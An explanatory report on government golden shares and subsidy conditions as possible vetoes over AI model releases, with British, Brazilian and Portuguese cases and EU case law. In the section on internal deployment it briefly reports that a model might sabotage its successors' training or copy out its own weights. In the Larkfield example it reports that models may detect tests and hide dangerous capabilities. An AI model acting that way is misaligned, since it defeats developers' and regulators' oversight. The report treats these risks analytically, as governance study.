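# Golden shares and subsidy conditions as tools for vetoing dangerous AI decisions

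## What golden shares and subsidy conditions are

A golden share is a special share, usually held by a government, that lets its holder block specified decisions by a company regardless of how much of the company it owns. A subsidy condition is an obligation that a company accepts in return for a grant, loan, tax credit, land or research funding. Golden shares became common in Britain in the 1980s, when the government sold state-owned companies to private investors and wanted to keep some say over who later owned them. By December 1987 the government held special shares in twelve companies, including British Gas, British Telecom and Rolls-Royce, according to *Golden Shares* (1987), a ministerial answer in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

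Both tools matter for AI because private companies build the most capable models and largely decide when to release them. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, withheld a model called Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic made that choice alone. At the time, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model. A golden share, or a condition on public money, might let a state block a particular developer's release without a new general law. That depends on who makes which decisions inside the company.

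### How a company decides

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* governs Anthropic, OpenAI and many other large American companies. Under this law, shareholders elect a board of directors and can usually remove it by majority vote. The board manages the business or directs those who do. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that in practice the board sets long-term plans and hires and fires the chief executive and other senior managers. The board relies on those managers for nearly everything else. A few large transactions, such as mergers, need the consent of both the board and the shareholders. Managers decide on product launches, which don't need shareholders' consent, and the law does not require a board vote on each one.

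Companies can vary this pattern. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. Formal authority can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but staff revolted and investors objected. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors responsible were leaving the board.

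### Where a golden share enters

A company may divide its shares into classes with different rights, set out in its charter (in Britain, its articles of association). A golden share is normally the only share in its class. It gives its holder a consent right, which means the company may not take specified steps without the holder's written agreement.

The defence manufacturer BAE Systems still has such a share. Under BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025), only the British business secretary, or that minister's successor or nominee, may hold it. It has a face value of £1 and carries no vote at shareholders' meetings. The articles themselves restrict foreign shareholdings and the citizenship of directors, and the share prevents the other shareholders from changing these and certain other articles unless the minister agrees in writing. British special shares generally followed this design.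 A minister's summary in Hansard (1996) lists a 15% limit on any one person's shareholding, a power for the board to remove the votes from any excess, and a clause protecting both against amendment. According to the summary, ministers cannot use such a share to interfere in the company's everyday running.

American law allows much longer lists. Ken Moelis, the founder of an investment bank, signed an agreement with the company that required the board to get his prior approval for eighteen kinds of action, including large debts, new lines of business costing more than $20 million, the annual budget, the appointment of senior officers and any merger. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down most of the agreement because restrictions that heavy on a board belong in the charter. The judge observed that Moelis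 could lawfully have had nearly all of it by taking "a single golden share", since the terms of a new class of shares become part of the charter.

Delaware's legislature responded the same year by amending the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. A company can now agree by contract with its shareholders not to take specified actions without their consent, as long as its charter could lawfully have contained the same term. The state's Supreme Court then reversed the Moelis ruling in January 2026 because the challenge had come too late, leaving the underlying question undecided (Akin Gump, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*, 2026). A Delaware company can therefore grant a government a consent right through either its charter or a shareholder contract. These rules do not limit consent rights to takeovers and asset sales, so a clause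 on AI models looks possible in principle, though no Delaware court has ruled on one.

The Moelis terms mostly restrained the board, which could not "authorize, approve or ratify" a listed act. A clause in that form would do little to stop managers from releasing a model without asking the board, so a clause meant to cover such releases would have to bind the company itself.

### Four other ways to hold influence

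A passive stake is a block of shares that a government holds for their value, with no board seat and little or no independent vote. Most of the stakes that the US government has recently taken in companies are passive. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, a survey by the investment bank Jefferies, describes them as typically minority holdings, "deliberately passive on governance", with the golden share in U.S. Steel as the exception. A state could own a tenth of a company on such terms and have less say over a takeover than the holder of a £1 special share. A government can also have a veto with no economic stake, as Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* notes. Proposals for public stakes in AI companies mix the aims of sharing out AI's gains and strengthening oversight, so Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which mechanisms serve each aim.

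A board seat lets its holder join the board's discussions and, above all, get information. Delaware law lets a company's charter give one class of shares the right to elect its own director, so a government could have a seat without owning much of the company. But on a board of nine or eleven, the other directors can normally outvote that one. Directors also owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whoever chose them, so a government's nominee could not simply carry out a ministry's instructions.

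Subsidy conditions are usually set by a contract, which binds the company that signed it for as long as the contract runs. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) points out that grants come with conditions that the government's shareholdings lack. The usual remedy is a clawback, the state's right to recover a subsidy when the recipient breaks a condition. A company can therefore decide to break the condition and repay the money. A clawback of $500 million might deter a struggling chipmaker, but it would be a much weaker deterrent to an AI developer that expected to earn many times that sum from a new model.

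Unlike all of these, general law covers every developer, including those that never took public money or issued a special share. A veto over one company leaves its competitors free to release an equally dangerous model a month later. General law has already replaced many of the older controls on takeovers. The law firm Keystone Law argues that Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers intervene in sensitive transactions, makes golden shares redundant in most circumstances. Model releases have had no equally well-established law. California and New York passed laws that require large developers to disclose information about risk, but as Just Security noted in April 2026, neither law lets regulators halt a deployment. In October 2026 Anthropic told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious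 risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). The case for golden shares and subsidy conditions in AI is therefore stronger for releases, where these tools have the least history, than for takeovers, where a statute often exists.

### Control decisions and release decisions

A change of control is a transaction that gives a new owner power over a company's decisions. It is rare for any one company. It is also slow and hard to hide, because in a Delaware merger the board must act first and the shareholders then vote. A buyer can instead bypass the board by acquiring a majority of the votes and replacing the directors, but disclosure rules for listed companies make large share purchases public. (At Anthropic, this route is closed unless the founders sell or give up votes.) Either way, the decision passes through the shareholders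 or the board, whose decisions a charter right is well suited to constrain. The law on consent rights is partly unsettled even for mergers. Laster left open whether a charter can require one shareholder's approval before the board may act on a merger, but accepted that a properly drafted separate vote for one class of shares would be valid.

A developer releases a model by making it available outside the company, either through a service the company runs or by publishing the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Leading developers do this several times a year. They test each model privately, and outsiders may not learn of it until the day it is announced. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, and the model became public six weeks later, on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and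 colleagues, 2026). GPT-4 spent roughly six months inside OpenAI before its launch, and the interval has generally shortened since. A government with a veto over releases would need to learn of the model during that interval, understand the test results and decide, perhaps within weeks and several times a year for each developer.

A veto on publishing a model's weights has to come before publication to have its full effect, because a later order to withdraw them reaches only the original publisher. When a developer instead runs a model as a service, users reach it through the developer's own computers, so the developer can still add safeguards, suspend accounts or withdraw the model after release. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy them, run them on their own machines and pass them on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that such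 models spread "quickly and irreversibly", that nobody can monitor them centrally, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Openness also has real benefits. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety work on a system close to the frontier.

Some of the danger arises even if a model is never released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal versions often run with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" variants trained to comply with any request, and they may have access to the company's code, its training runs and other AI systems. According to Delaney and colleagues, harm could come from the model misbehaving on its own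 initiative, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successors or copying its own weights out of the company, or from an employee misusing or stealing it. A developer may have commercial reasons to keep its best model private, since a system that speeds up AI research is worth more if competitors cannot use it.

A veto limited to releases would cover none of this, and it could prolong the period in which a dangerous model is used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper found that regulators cannot reliably determine which systems a company runs internally or what those systems can do, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear plants. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) identifies the same problem and proposes specific public and confidential disclosures to reduce it.

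### Five questions for every case

These differences yield five questions to ask of any right that a state holds over a company:

1. Who holds the right?
2. Which decisions does it cover?
3. How does the state learn of a decision in time?
4. Who decides whether to object, and by what standard?
5. What happens if the company disobeys?

Suppose a government gives Larkfield, a fictional AI developer, land and cheap power for a data centre, and receives one golden share in return. Larkfield's charter requires the science minister's written consent before anyone acquires more than 25% of the votes, or before the company gives outsiders access to any model that scores above a set level on a test of cyberattack skill.

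The minister who holds the right may have campaigned for the data centre and may want Larkfield to grow. A new government could also use the share quite differently.

The right covers a takeover and some releases. It does not cover internal deployment, so Larkfield's engineers may use the model indefinitely. It also does not cover a model that scores just under the threshold.

The minister will hear of a takeover bid when the market does, with time to respond, but depends on Larkfield for information about a release. The charter might require thirty days' notice with test results, but Larkfield's own staff run the tests. Even honest results could mislead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

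The minister decides alone, and the charter sets no standard for the decision. There is precedent for this. When a member of Parliament asked how the British government would use its special shares, a minister replied that it was "not possible to define in advance the circumstances" (Hansard, 1995). This discretion helps when nobody can foresee the danger, but it also lets a minister refuse consent for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a dispute over jobs, and gives a court little basis for judging the refusal.

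Disobedience has different consequences for the two decisions. If a buyer goes past 25%, Larkfield's board can disregard the excess votes, leaving the buyer with expensive shares and no control. If Larkfield launches the model as a service without consent, the government can ask a court to order it offline, but that won't undo what users have already done with it. If Larkfield publishes the weights, the government can sue within days and perhaps take back the land, but other people will already have copies.

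## Golden shares in Britain and Brazil

A newly privatised company could face a takeover bid as soon as its shares began trading. According to a minister's 1996 summary in Hansard, British ministers used special shares to delay or block a new owner, but only in companies where the government judged it needed "specific limited powers".

The government's reasons for creating golden shares varied. When it sold the carmaker Jaguar in August 1984, it issued a share to protect the company from unwelcome bids "in its formative years as an independent company", as a minister explained in Hansard (1986). That share was due to lapse on 31 December 1990. The share in Britoil, a North Sea oil producer that the government formed from the British National Oil Corporation, had no end date. Nigel Lawson set it up in 1982, as energy secretary, to keep control of Britoil out of "unacceptable hands". In 1988,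 as Chancellor of the Exchequer, he had to decide which owners were unacceptable.

Most special shares protected the 15% limit on shareholdings and let the government give up the share at any time for its face value. Companies with defence or security work often accepted further terms on the appointment and nationality of chief executives and other directors, total foreign ownership, and the disposal of material assets. By November 1996 the government held special shares in nineteen companies, including BT, Rolls-Royce and a Belfast airport (Hansard, 1996).

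To exceed the usual 15% limit, a bidder needed both a 75% shareholder vote to change the articles and the minister's written consent. If the minister did nothing, the limit stayed, so the government did not have to notice a bid, investigate it and object before a deadline. This default is very useful to a government that is slow or poorly informed.

### Britoil and BP, 1987–88

Britoil's share worked differently, by letting the government outvote a buyer rather than by blocking the purchase. Lawson described its powers to the House of Commons on 11 January 1988 (Hansard, 1988). If a bidder made a formal offer for more than half of Britoil's shares, or obtained control of that many, article 71C of the company's articles let the government call a shareholders' meeting and outvote everyone else on any resolution. Another article put the directors in charge of the business "to the exclusion of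 the company in general meeting". The government could therefore prevent even a buyer who owned almost all of Britoil from choosing the people who ran it.

BP, Britain's largest company, tested the government's golden share in Britoil by proposing to take the company over. At first, Treasury minister Norman Lamont told MPs only that the government "would consider all the circumstances" if a bid came, according to Hansard. On 18 December 1987 the Treasury went further, announcing that in present circumstances it intended to use the share to prevent any bidder from gaining control of Britoil's board. It repeated this on 23 December, after the Takeover Panel, which supervises bids in Britain, issued a statement about BP's proposed offer.

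BP continued its bid anyway. In the January debate John Smith, speaking for the opposition, pointed out that Lawson had once predicted the share would be "a formidable deterrent". Members from several parties pressed Lawson to promise that Britoil would remain independent, but he would say only that the government would use the share for as long as the national interest required. Charles Kennedy mentioned an accusation that Britoil was using tactics to push the offer up from about 450p a share to 600p, and Lawson declined to comment. By 1 February BP had a majority of Britoil's shares, and three weeks later it had about 80%.

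Lawson then told the Commons on 23 February, according to Hansard, that the government did not intend to use any of the share's rights as long as BP kept a set of undertakings. BP would seek to raise the recoverable reserves of Britoil's fields by at least 5%. It planned to spend between £300 million and £325 million a year on exploration by 1990, compared with about £200 million for the two companies in 1988. BP would make Glasgow the headquarters for its British, Norwegian and Irish exploration and production, and move between 50 and 75 senior staff to Scotland. The takeover would not reduce total employment in Aberdeen and Glasgow. The government would also have a say in choosing Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors.

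Smith called the arrangement a "pathetic exercise in window dressing" and said that the share's purpose had been to keep Britoil independent. Lawson answered that he had promised only to deter owners the government considered unacceptable, and that BP, on these terms, was acceptable. Ministers' statements in 1982 supported both readings. Lawson had spoken of unacceptable bidders but also of protecting Britoil's character as an independent company, and a colleague had told the Commons that the articles contained "effective safeguards for Britoil's independence". The articles did not settle which of these aims the government's powers should serve.

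The undertakings were also weaker than they first sounded. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, noted that BP said only that it "expects" to increase its support for university research. Alex Salmond, of the Scottish National Party, said that the promised exploration budget was smaller than what the two companies had spent in 1985. Lawson replied that the oil price had collapsed in early 1986, so the fair comparison was with current spending. That was a reasonable reply, but it also meant that the government was getting a promise to expand from a low level.

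Lawson said that if BP broke its word, the government could use the share to replace Britoil's entire board. This was a very large penalty for, say, drilling ten wells too few, and the share provided no milder remedy, such as a fine or an order to drill. BP could reasonably have guessed that ministers would hesitate to sack the board of a working oil company over a modest shortfall.

The government ended the arrangement on 20 July 1990. Peter Morrison, the energy minister, told the Commons that BP had kept its promises and that he would redeem the share (Hansard, 1990). Britoil's producing fields had gained 67 million barrels of reserves, an increase of 24.5%, when BP had promised 5%. BP planned 87 wells and £310 million of exploration spending for the year, and it employed about 500 more people in Scotland.

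The opposition disputed this. Frank Dobson, its energy spokesman, said that the Commons energy committee had recommended keeping the share for now and had not been convinced that BP had honoured the spirit of its promises on jobs. McGregor, who covered the government's reply to the committee for the Scottish newspaper *The Herald*, found the reply considerably softer on BP than the committee had been. Dobson also objected that BP was counting wells on acreage it had sold. Morrison's own breakdown partly supported this objection, because BP would operate only 39 of the 87 wells, while partners and other companies would drill the rest. Morrison replied that he had a categorical assurance that all 87 would go ahead.

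Some of the disagreement arose because the department that monitored BP also wanted a busy North Sea and disliked intervening in companies, as Morrison said openly. He added that BP's letter covered only the period "up to 1990", so afterwards the company would operate like any other. The government had swapped a power with no expiry date for commitments that lasted about two years. Those commitments may well have been worth having, but Britoil had lost its independence, which many Scottish members thought the share existed to protect.

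### Jaguar and Ford, 1989

Jaguar's golden share had the standard 15% limit, and by the autumn of 1989 it had fourteen months left. The company was struggling with the cost of new models, a weak American market and Japanese competition. Its chairman, Sir John Egan, was talking to possible partners. Ford and General Motors were interested.

On 31 October Nicholas Ridley, the trade secretary, announced that he would consent to lifting the limit once 75% of shareholders' votes supported the change. He said in his statement (Hansard 1989) that many people believed Jaguar needed a financially and technically stronger partner, and that speculation about how he might use his power was distorting everyone's decisions. He thought it better to settle the matter before a bid arrived than during one. From then on the government would consider only whether a new owner raised competition concerns.

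Ridley did not consult the company. He told the Commons that doing so would have been wrong because the share was the government's to use, but that he had informed the managers so that the statement would not surprise them. According to a minister's later answer in Hansard's *jaguar plc*, Egan heard at 11.45 that morning, less than four hours before Ridley spoke. *Britain Eases Curb On Jaguar* (Prokesch, 1989) reported that the move did surprise Jaguar.

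Within days, Ford bid $2.38 billion for Jaguar ($13.32 a share), nearly twice the company's earlier market value, according to *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989). Jaguar's shareholders therefore gained a lot from the waiver. General Motors declined to compete and said publicly that the price "could not be justified".

Bryan Gould, for the opposition, asked why Ridley had not first used the share to get assurances from the bidders, as Lawson had done with BP. Ridley answered that safeguarding the company's interests was the board's job, and that the share was about to expire, which would leave him "in no position whatsoever" if a bid developed later. The second answer has some force, since a bidder that disliked the government's terms could have waited for the share to expire. But waiting fourteen months risked losing the company to a rival, and Ridley did not find out what Ford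 or General Motors would have offered to avoid the wait. A Conservative member for Coventry said that both bidders had already committed to keeping research and corporate control in the city, but Ridley did not make any of these commitments a condition of his consent.

Gould's position was awkward too, because Ridley read out two letters in which Gould had urged him to end the uncertainty. In the second, Gould had warned that the worst course would be to say nothing until the end of 1990 and then allow a free-for-all with no assurances. Ridley avoided the delay but did not obtain the assurances.

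Several members asked about jobs, component suppliers and research. Ridley replied that the share had never given any government control over the location of plants, research and development, or new models, and that using it for those purposes would have been quite wrong. This was a stricter view than that of Lawson, a minister in the same government, who less than two years earlier had used the Britoil special share to obtain promises about a headquarters, a research project and the number of jobs. The two ministers differed because they had different ideas of what a special share was for, not because the law had changed. Lawson also had a stronger bargaining position because the Britoil share had no expiry date.

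### National Power and Southern Company, 1996

National Power's golden share carried the same 15% limit as Jaguar's, but it lasted indefinitely. In 1996 Ian Lang, the trade secretary, refused to lift the limit. This stopped a bid worth more than £8 billion before anyone had formally made it, as The Independent's *Lang's hold on golden shares stuns generators* reported.

National Power generated about a quarter of Britain's electricity. On 16 April 1996 Southern Company, an American utility, announced that it was considering a transaction with National Power. Southern had bought South Western Electricity, a regional supplier, for £1.1 billion the year before. National Power's shares rose 56.5p to 578p after the announcement, which valued the company at £8.3 billion, according to The Independent. Investors plainly thought the government might allow a deal.

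To make this easier, Southern held provisional talks with possible buyers for some of National Power's power stations, so that it would have a smaller share of the market after the deal. The Independent reported that Lang refused to meet Southern's executives or their representatives. On 2 May he announced that he would keep the special shares in both National Power and its rival PowerGen. He said it was important that the two remained independent generating companies while the market was "not yet fully competitive". He would consider giving up the shares once there was adequate competition in generation and supply.

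National Power's shares fell 32p to 527p, and PowerGen's fell 12p to 536p. Southern Company gave up the deal. Its *Release issued regarding National Power* (1996) states that the decision, with later clarification, "blocks its intended transaction". The company maintained that the deal would have sped up competition and lowered prices.

This case comes closest of the British ones to a clean veto, and it took very little effort. Lang only had to say that he would leave the limit where it was, and Southern believed him. He did not have to prove anything to a court or even turn down a formal application. The limit applied at any price, so Southern could not have got round it by paying more.

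His reasons were less satisfactory. The electricity regulator, Stephen Littlechild, had warned two days earlier that he would oppose this takeover because Southern already owned a regional supplier. Lang's statement went further and seemed to rule out every bidder, including those with no other interest in the power industry. Analysts told *The Independent* that they could not follow his reasoning. One source thought the statement made Lang's recent decision to stop the two generators from buying regional suppliers look more political. A bidder from outside the industry would not have threatened competition, but the share set no test for a refusal, so Lang did not need to answer this objection.

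The government later redeemed both shares at the companies' request. A minister explained in Hansard (2001) that the trade secretary had considered whether they were still necessary, given a competitive market and stronger regulation. In 2004, after the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's share in the airports company BAA, the government redeemed its shares in five energy companies, including Scottish Power and National Grid Transco. It told Parliament that law and regulation now protected the same objectives, according to Hansard (2004). The special shares in defence companies remained in place and became more elaborate.

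### QinetiQ: a veto over activities

QinetiQ is a defence technology business that used to be part of the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. The ministry sold 37.5% of it in February 2003, mostly to the American investment firm Carlyle, and floated the company on the London Stock Exchange in February 2006. According to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), the sales had raised £576 million after costs.

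The sale created two problems that the Jaguar and Britoil sales had not. The ministry relied on QinetiQ for impartial advice about which weapons and equipment to buy, and QinetiQ would now have private shareholders and a reason to sell things. The ministry also depended on particular test facilities that a new owner might close. A limit on shareholdings would not have solved either problem.

The special share therefore went much further. QinetiQ's *Articles of Association* (2010) let the defence secretary veto "any contract, transaction, arrangement or activity" that the minister thought might lead to unacceptable ownership, influence or control, contrary to British defence or security interests. The minister could also veto any that would breach QinetiQ's rules on impartiality or otherwise be contrary to those interests. The minister could order the board to take any action the minister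 thought necessary to protect those interests.

Because QinetiQ's clause uses the word "activity", a clause in the same form would have covered internal deployment, unlike the one that the fictional developer Larkfield accepted. The minister would have needed only to consider the use of a model contrary to national security, not to show that the model had crossed a test threshold. A veto this broad is also easy to abuse, so a developer would have good reason to resist it.

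#### Strategic assets

The articles protected a list of "strategic assets", which the ministry and the company agreed in writing. QinetiQ's current description gives certain testing facilities as an example. QinetiQ needed the ministry's written consent before it could sell, destroy or close any of these assets, or stop the operations that used them. It also had to maintain them to a standard that the ministry set.

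If QinetiQ wanted to sell one of these assets, it first had to offer it to the ministry and disclose any price that another buyer had proposed. The ministry could ask for documents, which QinetiQ had to supply within 21 days. The ministry had at least 90 days to accept the offer. If it declined, QinetiQ could sell only on the terms it had disclosed, and had to start the process again if the sale did not finish within 180 days of the original notice.

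The ministry could also force the company holding the asset to sell it to the ministry if the company became insolvent, if it left the QinetiQ group without consent, or if the minister decided that someone unacceptable had gained influence over it. The two sides had agreed in writing how to value the asset, so that a dispute over price would not delay the transfer.

A ninety-day period suits a missile range, which will still exist when the period ends, but it would be a poor fit for an AI release because a developer may launch a model within weeks of first using it internally. A similar period in an AI clause would either delay most releases considerably or, if the developer could proceed in the meantime, end too late to prevent the release.

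#### Unacceptable shareholders

Under QinetiQ's articles, the minister could act against anyone with 3% or more of the voting shares whose stake would, in the minister's opinion, be contrary to defence or security interests. The threshold was 10% for a shareholder with a conflict of interest, such as an arms manufacturer that supplied the British government's other contractors and might gain from influencing QinetiQ's advice.

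QinetiQ's directors had to tell the ministry within two business days of learning that anyone held more than 3%. The ministry could make the company ask that investor for information, and the investor had ten business days to reply. If the minister then judged the investor unacceptable, the directors had to send a notice that suspended the investor's votes and dividends and required the investor to sell shares, normally within ten business days. If the investor did not sell enough, the minister could require the directors to sell the shares at the best price they could reasonably get. The investor received the money but had no claim for any loss.

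Under the articles, these decisions were "final and conclusive" and nobody had to give reasons for them. A court might still have reviewed a minister's decision, since a company's articles do not settle the scope of public law. But the arrangement was a strong practical sanction, because the company itself could take away the investor's votes and sell the shares without waiting for the government to win a lawsuit.

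#### Conflicts of interest and information

A minister cannot veto an activity without knowing about it, so the articles set up a reporting system inside the company. A compliance committee met at least four times a year, and its chair was a non-executive director whom the ministry had to approve and could remove. The ministry could send an observer. One senior executive had to apply the rules on impartiality, confidentiality and security, and another had to audit how well the rules worked and report to the committee.

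The shares in Jaguar, Britoil and National Power came with nothing like this, and they hardly needed it, because a takeover bid is public. This may be the most useful part of the QinetiQ model for an AI veto. An observer on a developer's safety committee could learn of a dangerous model while it was still in testing, but would still see mostly what the company's staff chose to present. The *Twenty-Fourth Report* of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee raised a similar worry about QinetiQ, concluding that the internal barriers protecting the independence of the company's advice "require active monitoring".

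The share's rules also applied less strictly to some parts of the QinetiQ group. QinetiQ and its wholly owned British subsidiaries had an absolute duty to comply. For other parts of the group, including foreign subsidiaries, QinetiQ only had to do what a reasonable person could do to make them comply. The articles did stop QinetiQ from escaping the impartiality rules by moving work to a group company it did not control. An AI developer with data centres and research staff in several countries would need an equally explicit rule about moving a model abroad.

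These terms date from 2010. Shareholders adopted new articles in July 2012, with 99.92% of the votes in favour according to *Result of AGM* (2012), and again in 2019. QinetiQ's *Directors' report and statutory information* (2025) confirms that the defence secretary still holds the share. Its summary of the terms includes rights to promote the impartiality rules, to buy strategic assets in certain circumstances and to make some investors sell, and a requirement that either the chairman or the chief executive be British. The summary omits the general veto over contracts and activities, but it is not exhaustive. QinetiQ evidently accepts large investors in the ordinary course, since the biggest held 12.63% of the company in March 2025.

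The 2010 articles did not require the minister to announce a veto, and a company that expects a refusal may drop a plan without asking. A lack of public vetoes would therefore be weak evidence that the share gives the ministry little influence.

The ministry also has influence as QinetiQ's main customer in this field. Several of its contracts require government approval before control of the relevant QinetiQ company changes hands. Under a ten-year engineering agreement that began in 2018 and a maritime agreement that began in 2023, the ministry may end the contract if a change of control goes ahead without approval. QinetiQ therefore risks losing revenue as well as a legal dispute. A government that buys a great deal from an AI developer could write similar terms into its contracts, although the developer could accept the loss, as with a clawback.

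### Embraer: a veto over military technology

Brazil took a more selective approach with Embraer, which makes passenger jets as well as military aircraft. The government privatised the company in 1994 and kept a golden share. Embraer's bylaws let it veto:

- a change to the company's name or corporate purpose;
- a change to its logo, or to how the company uses it;
- the creation or alteration of military programmes, whether or not Brazil takes part in them;
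- the training of third parties in technology for military programmes;
- an interruption in the supply of maintenance and spare parts for military aircraft;
- a transfer of control of the company;
- changes to the share's own rights and to certain related bylaws.

Embraer's bylaws let the Brazilian government veto training in technology for military programmes before it happens. The timing matters because once Embraer's engineers have taught a foreign company how to build a military system, Brazil cannot take back that knowledge, just as a developer cannot recall published model weights. Technology for military programmes is fairly easy to recognise in an aircraft factory. But a general-purpose AI model can both write marketing copy and find security flaws, so a clause confined to military technology might not cover it at all.

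Brazil's default is also weaker than the one in the British ownership limits. Embraer's board considers a proposal and then notifies the government, and it can go ahead if the government doesn't object within thirty days. Under Jaguar's articles, the 15% limit stayed in force if the minister said nothing.

#### The Boeing deal

Boeing's attempt to buy most of Embraer's passenger jet business publicly tested Brazil's golden share. In early talks Boeing was willing to leave the share in place, and the structure the companies settled on made this easier. Embraer would move its commercial aircraft business into a new company. Boeing would pay $4.2 billion for 80% of it, and Embraer would keep the rest. Embraer's defence business would stay with the existing company, where Brazil held its share. However, the two firms also planned a joint venture to sell the KC-390 military transport aircraft,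 with Embraer holding 51%.

The deal still needed the government's agreement. Jair Bolsonaro became president on 1 January 2019 and within days expressed concern that Embraer's remaining 20% might eventually pass to Boeing too. On 10 January, after a meeting with ministers and military commanders, his government announced that it would not use its veto, because the final terms preserved Brazil's sovereignty and national interests. Embraer's shareholders approved the deal the following month.

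The share probably influenced the deal even though the government never used it against Boeing. Both companies knew from the start that Brazil could refuse a transfer of control and that it cared most about military work, so they designed a deal that kept most of that work under Brazilian control. It is hard to tell how far they would have done so without the share, because Embraer had its own reasons to stay close to the Brazilian air force, its most important military customer.

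On 25 April 2020 Boeing ended the agreement, saying that Embraer had not met the necessary conditions by the deadline. Embraer denied this and accused Boeing of inventing reasons to escape the purchase. At the time, the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, and Boeing's 737 MAX was still grounded. Embraer had already spent heavily on separating out its commercial business. Brazil's golden share could have stopped the sale, but it could not make Boeing complete it. The two companies went to arbitration, and in 2024 Boeing agreed to pay Embraer $150 million.

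## Portugal Telecom and the European Court's rulings

European Union members have less freedom than Brazil to hold golden shares. EU law protects the free movement of capital, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a government to the European Court of Justice for restricting it. Portugal first used its golden shares in Portugal Telecom on 30 June 2010, and eight days later the Court ruled that holding them broke EU law.

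### The sale of Vivo, 2010

Portugal Telecom and the Spanish company Telefónica each owned half of Brasilcel, a holding company that owned 60% of Vivo, Brazil's leading mobile phone company. Telefónica offered €5.7 billion and then €6.5 billion for Portugal Telecom's half, according to *EU rules against Portugal's use of golden share in Brazil deal*. On 29 June, the day before Portugal Telecom's shareholders voted, Telefónica raised the offer to €7.15 billion.

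Telefónica also owned about 10% of Portugal Telecom, so it could have voted on its own offer. It announced that it had sold most of this stake, but the Portuguese financial regulator ruled that Telefónica still controlled the votes, according to *An Iberian falling out*. The government asked state-owned banks that held shares to vote against the sale, but shareholders approved it. Holders of just under 70% of the shares voted, and 73.9% of those votes were in favour, according to Telecompaper's *Portugal govt blocks Vivo sale to Telefonica*.

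The government then vetoed the sale with 500 special shares, the only ones it had kept when it privatised the company. The prime minister, José Sócrates, said he was acting "in the national interest" (Hatton, 2010, *Portugal blocks Telefonica bid for Vivo*). The veto surprised many people, perhaps including the company's chief executive, Zeinal Bava. Connectivity Business News reported that he had expressly said the government would not use the shares at this meeting. The meeting's chairman treated the offer as rejected, and the board sought legal advice.

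Telefónica renewed its offer on 7 July. The Court ruled the next day, in a case the Commission had brought against the golden shares in 2008. Connectivity Business News noted that the judges did not say whether their ruling undid the previous week's veto. The question stopped mattering on 28 July, when Portugal Telecom agreed to sell its half of Brasilcel to Telefónica for €7.5 billion and arranged to buy a minority stake in Oi, another Brazilian operator.

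The veto therefore delayed the sale by four weeks and raised the price by €350 million, or about 5%. Portugal Telecom's shareholders had already accepted the lower price, so without the veto they would probably have received it. Almost all of the extra money went to them, because the state owned only 500 shares. The delay also gave the company time to arrange another investment in Brazil. But if the government wanted to keep Portugal Telecom in Vivo, the veto failed.

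Four weeks could be much more useful to a government that needed time to examine a dangerous AI model. Portugal's veto took effect immediately, before any court had considered whether this use of it was justified. An unjustified veto that took effect as quickly would harm a developer, since a court might not hear the case until competitors had released better models.

### The Court's test

The European Court of Justice asks whether a special right restricts the movement of capital, whether a public interest can justify the restriction, and whether the right goes further than that interest requires. It explains this test most fully in two judgments of 4 June 2002, *Commission v France* and *Commission v Belgium*.

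Governments nearly always lose on the first point. France argued that its rules treated French and foreign investors alike, but the Court answered that the EU treaty prohibits more than discrimination. A rule restricts the movement of capital if it is likely to discourage people in other member states from investing. In Portugal Telecom, the Court described two ways a golden share can discourage investment. A large investor gets less say over the company than its money would normally buy, because the government has more say than its own shareholding warrants. Smaller investors may stay away because the share price can fall if the government refuses to approve a profitable decision.

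The treaty also prohibits restrictions on capital from outside the EU. This would matter to a European AI developer with American investors.

A government can then argue that the restriction serves public security or another overriding public interest. The Court reads public security narrowly, requiring "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society", and a government cannot decide for itself what counts as such a threat. The Court readily accepted that keeping fuel available in a crisis met this standard.

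Most of the disputes concern the last point, proportionality. The right must help to achieve its aim, and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve it. If investors or companies need a minister's prior permission, they must be able to find out the criteria beforehand and challenge a refusal in court. The Court prefers a system in which the company may act unless the minister objects, because this leaves the initiative with the company.

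Portugal failed here too, because neither its privatisation laws nor Portugal Telecom's articles set out when ministers could use their powers. The Court held that such wide discretion was disproportionate, according to Telecompaper. The government may have been sincere in explaining the Vivo veto as "in the national interest", but investors could not have predicted a veto from that phrase.

### Why France lost and Belgium won

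France and Belgium both wanted to protect their energy supplies. In 1993 France gave itself a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. An investor needed the economics minister's approval to hold more than a tenth of Elf's capital or votes, and needed it again to go above a fifth and a third. The minister could also stop Elf from selling controlling stakes in four subsidiaries, including those in Gabon and Congo, or using those stakes as collateral.

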